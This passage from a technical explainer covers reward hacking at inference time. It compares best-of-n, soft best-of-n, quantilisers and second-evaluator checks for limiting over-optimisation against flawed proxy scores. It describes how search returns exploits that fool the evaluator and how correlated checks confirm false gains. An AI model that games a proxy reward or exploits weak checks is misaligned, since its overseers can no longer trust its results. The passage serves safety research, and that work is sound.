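| Average true value | | | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The soft rule gives candidate D a weight of e^3.2 ≈ 24.5. The weights of all five candidates add up to 97.3, so D is chosen 25% of the time. The quantiliser keeps the top two candidates and picks either with equal probability. Under pessimism, the cut-off is 0.4, so D's weight is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.24 ≈ 1.67, and its probability is a fifth of that, or about 33%.

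All three rules beat best-of-5, which does no better here than picking at random. How the three rank against each other depends on the numbers chosen. If the evaluator were right about E as well, best-of-5 would score 1.0 and the others between 0.86 and 0.90, so a less sharp rule scores lower whenever the evaluator can be trusted.

### Choosing how sharply to select

*Hedging* sets n or λ by comparing proxy scores with true scores on a sample. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Let v(u) be the average true value at that percentile. For best-of-n, the algorithm looks for the n at which

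∫₀¹ v(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the average true value changes with n, so the solution marks a peak or a trough. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that u and v have zero covariance among the outputs the rule would return, so sharpening should stop once a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true value among those outputs. In the five-candidate example, the covariance reaches zero very close to λ = 4.

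Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and adds one. Its single parameter can vary continuously, and the result stays within 0.007 nats of the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

Their theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the average true value has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This needs a further condition on how true value varies with the proxy score. Without that condition, a loop that stops at the first peak can miss better outputs beyond it. Suppose outputs are good (value 1) between the 50th and 95th percentiles of proxy score and again above the 99.95th, and bad (value 0) elsewhere. The average true value under best-of-n is then 0.75 at n = 4, about 0.05 at n = 100 and more than 0.99 at n = 10,000.

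Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that was right except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where best-of-n eventually made outputs worse, tuning λ kept the true reward near its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0.

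Most of the effort goes into collecting the sample of true scores, which must be large enough to include rare exploits and come from the settings that the search ends up using.

### What quantilisation guarantees

Quantilisation needs no true scores, because its guarantee comes from the base distribution. It makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantiliser, which picks from the top 10%, has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution.

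If 0.1% of outputs are exploits, a 0.1-quantiliser returns one at most 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. Most of this difference arises because the quantiliser applies less optimisation pressure. Its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, the same as best-of-26. Best-of-26 returns a top-scoring exploit 2.6% of the time, and its average output is at the 96th percentile of proxy scores, compared with the 95th for the quantiliser. At equal divergence, quantilisation more than halves the risk of returning an exploit for a small loss of proxy score.

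Carey shows that if the proxy never underrates an output, the quantiliser's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average loss that the proxy fails to count on outputs from the base distribution. Under the same condition, no other strategy has a better worst case. If the proxy can underrate outputs without limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

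Carey tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed proxy. The hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, for example, so the agent trained to maximise that reward fell over. Quantilisers beat the reward-maximising agent on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation of human players only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied. Avoiding the exploit was therefore easier than improving on the base distribution.

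*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the related objection that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also questions whether the advantage justifies the extra computation.

The main difficulty with using a quantiliser in an outer loop is choosing the base distribution. In the earlier steering example, a small region of settings produced exploits in one output out of ten. If the loop has already moved to that region and the base distribution is the outputs produced there, exploits could fill the top tenth that a 0.1-quantiliser samples from, so every output it returns may be an exploit. To avoid this, the base distribution would have to include random settings from the whole allowed range, which gives up much of the benefit of steering. MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantiliser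 makes ten choices, each depending on the last, and can make each option up to ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

### Checking the winner with a second evaluator

A second evaluator can score the winning output after the search has ended. Because it runs only once, it can be slower and more expensive than the evaluator used during the search, such as a laboratory test or a careful human review.

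In the example with normal errors, the winner of best-of-1,000 has an average proxy score of 4.58, half of which is error. A second evaluator with independent errors gives it an average of 2.29, which is its average true goal value. A similar evaluator will tend to make the same error as the first. If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second gives the winner an average of 2.29 + 0.8 × 2.29 = 4.12, which appears to confirm most of the false gain.

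Evaluators trained on different data or with different random seeds may still make errors that are too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising for one reward model often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data. Even a similar model can therefore reveal some over-optimisation, though not the errors that both models share. In Bhatnagar's experiment with images, scores from the automatic judge most like the picker showed no gap where people found one. An evaluator that works differently, such as by running code instead of reading it, is more likely to make different errors.

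The check is also weaker if the loop can try another candidate after each failure. Suppose the second evaluator wrongly passes 10% of exploits, and a search has produced 20 exploits that outscore every legitimate output. If the second evaluator's errors are independent, a loop that works down the ranking until something passes will return an exploit 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate the first evaluator as well as to try the next candidate.

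### Matching the measure to the failure

| Failure | How it shows | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a small selection set | The winner's score falls on new items | More selection items, and an audit set for reporting | Selecting less sharply |
| A flawed evaluator | The score holds on new items, but a different kind of evaluator disagrees | Repairing the evaluator, or a second one whose errors differ | More items, or an ensemble with the same flaw |
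| Outputs outside the evaluator's competence | Evaluators agree on ordinary outputs but not on selected ones | Stopping earlier, tighter bounds, pessimism, softer selection | Testing the evaluator only on ordinary outputs |

Choosing the wrong remedy for over-optimisation can lower the goal value achieved. With independent normal errors, the highest scorer is still the best choice, and a 0.1-quantiliser would reach an average goal value of only 1.24, compared with 2.29 for best-of-1,000. Taking more measurements would reduce the noise without sacrificing the higher average from best-of-1,000.

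Softer selection still often returns a common exploit, so the exploit has to be blocked directly. In Poudel and colleagues' cache search, for example, checking how many tokens each rule kept would remove the exploit at every setting and every level of optimisation pressure.
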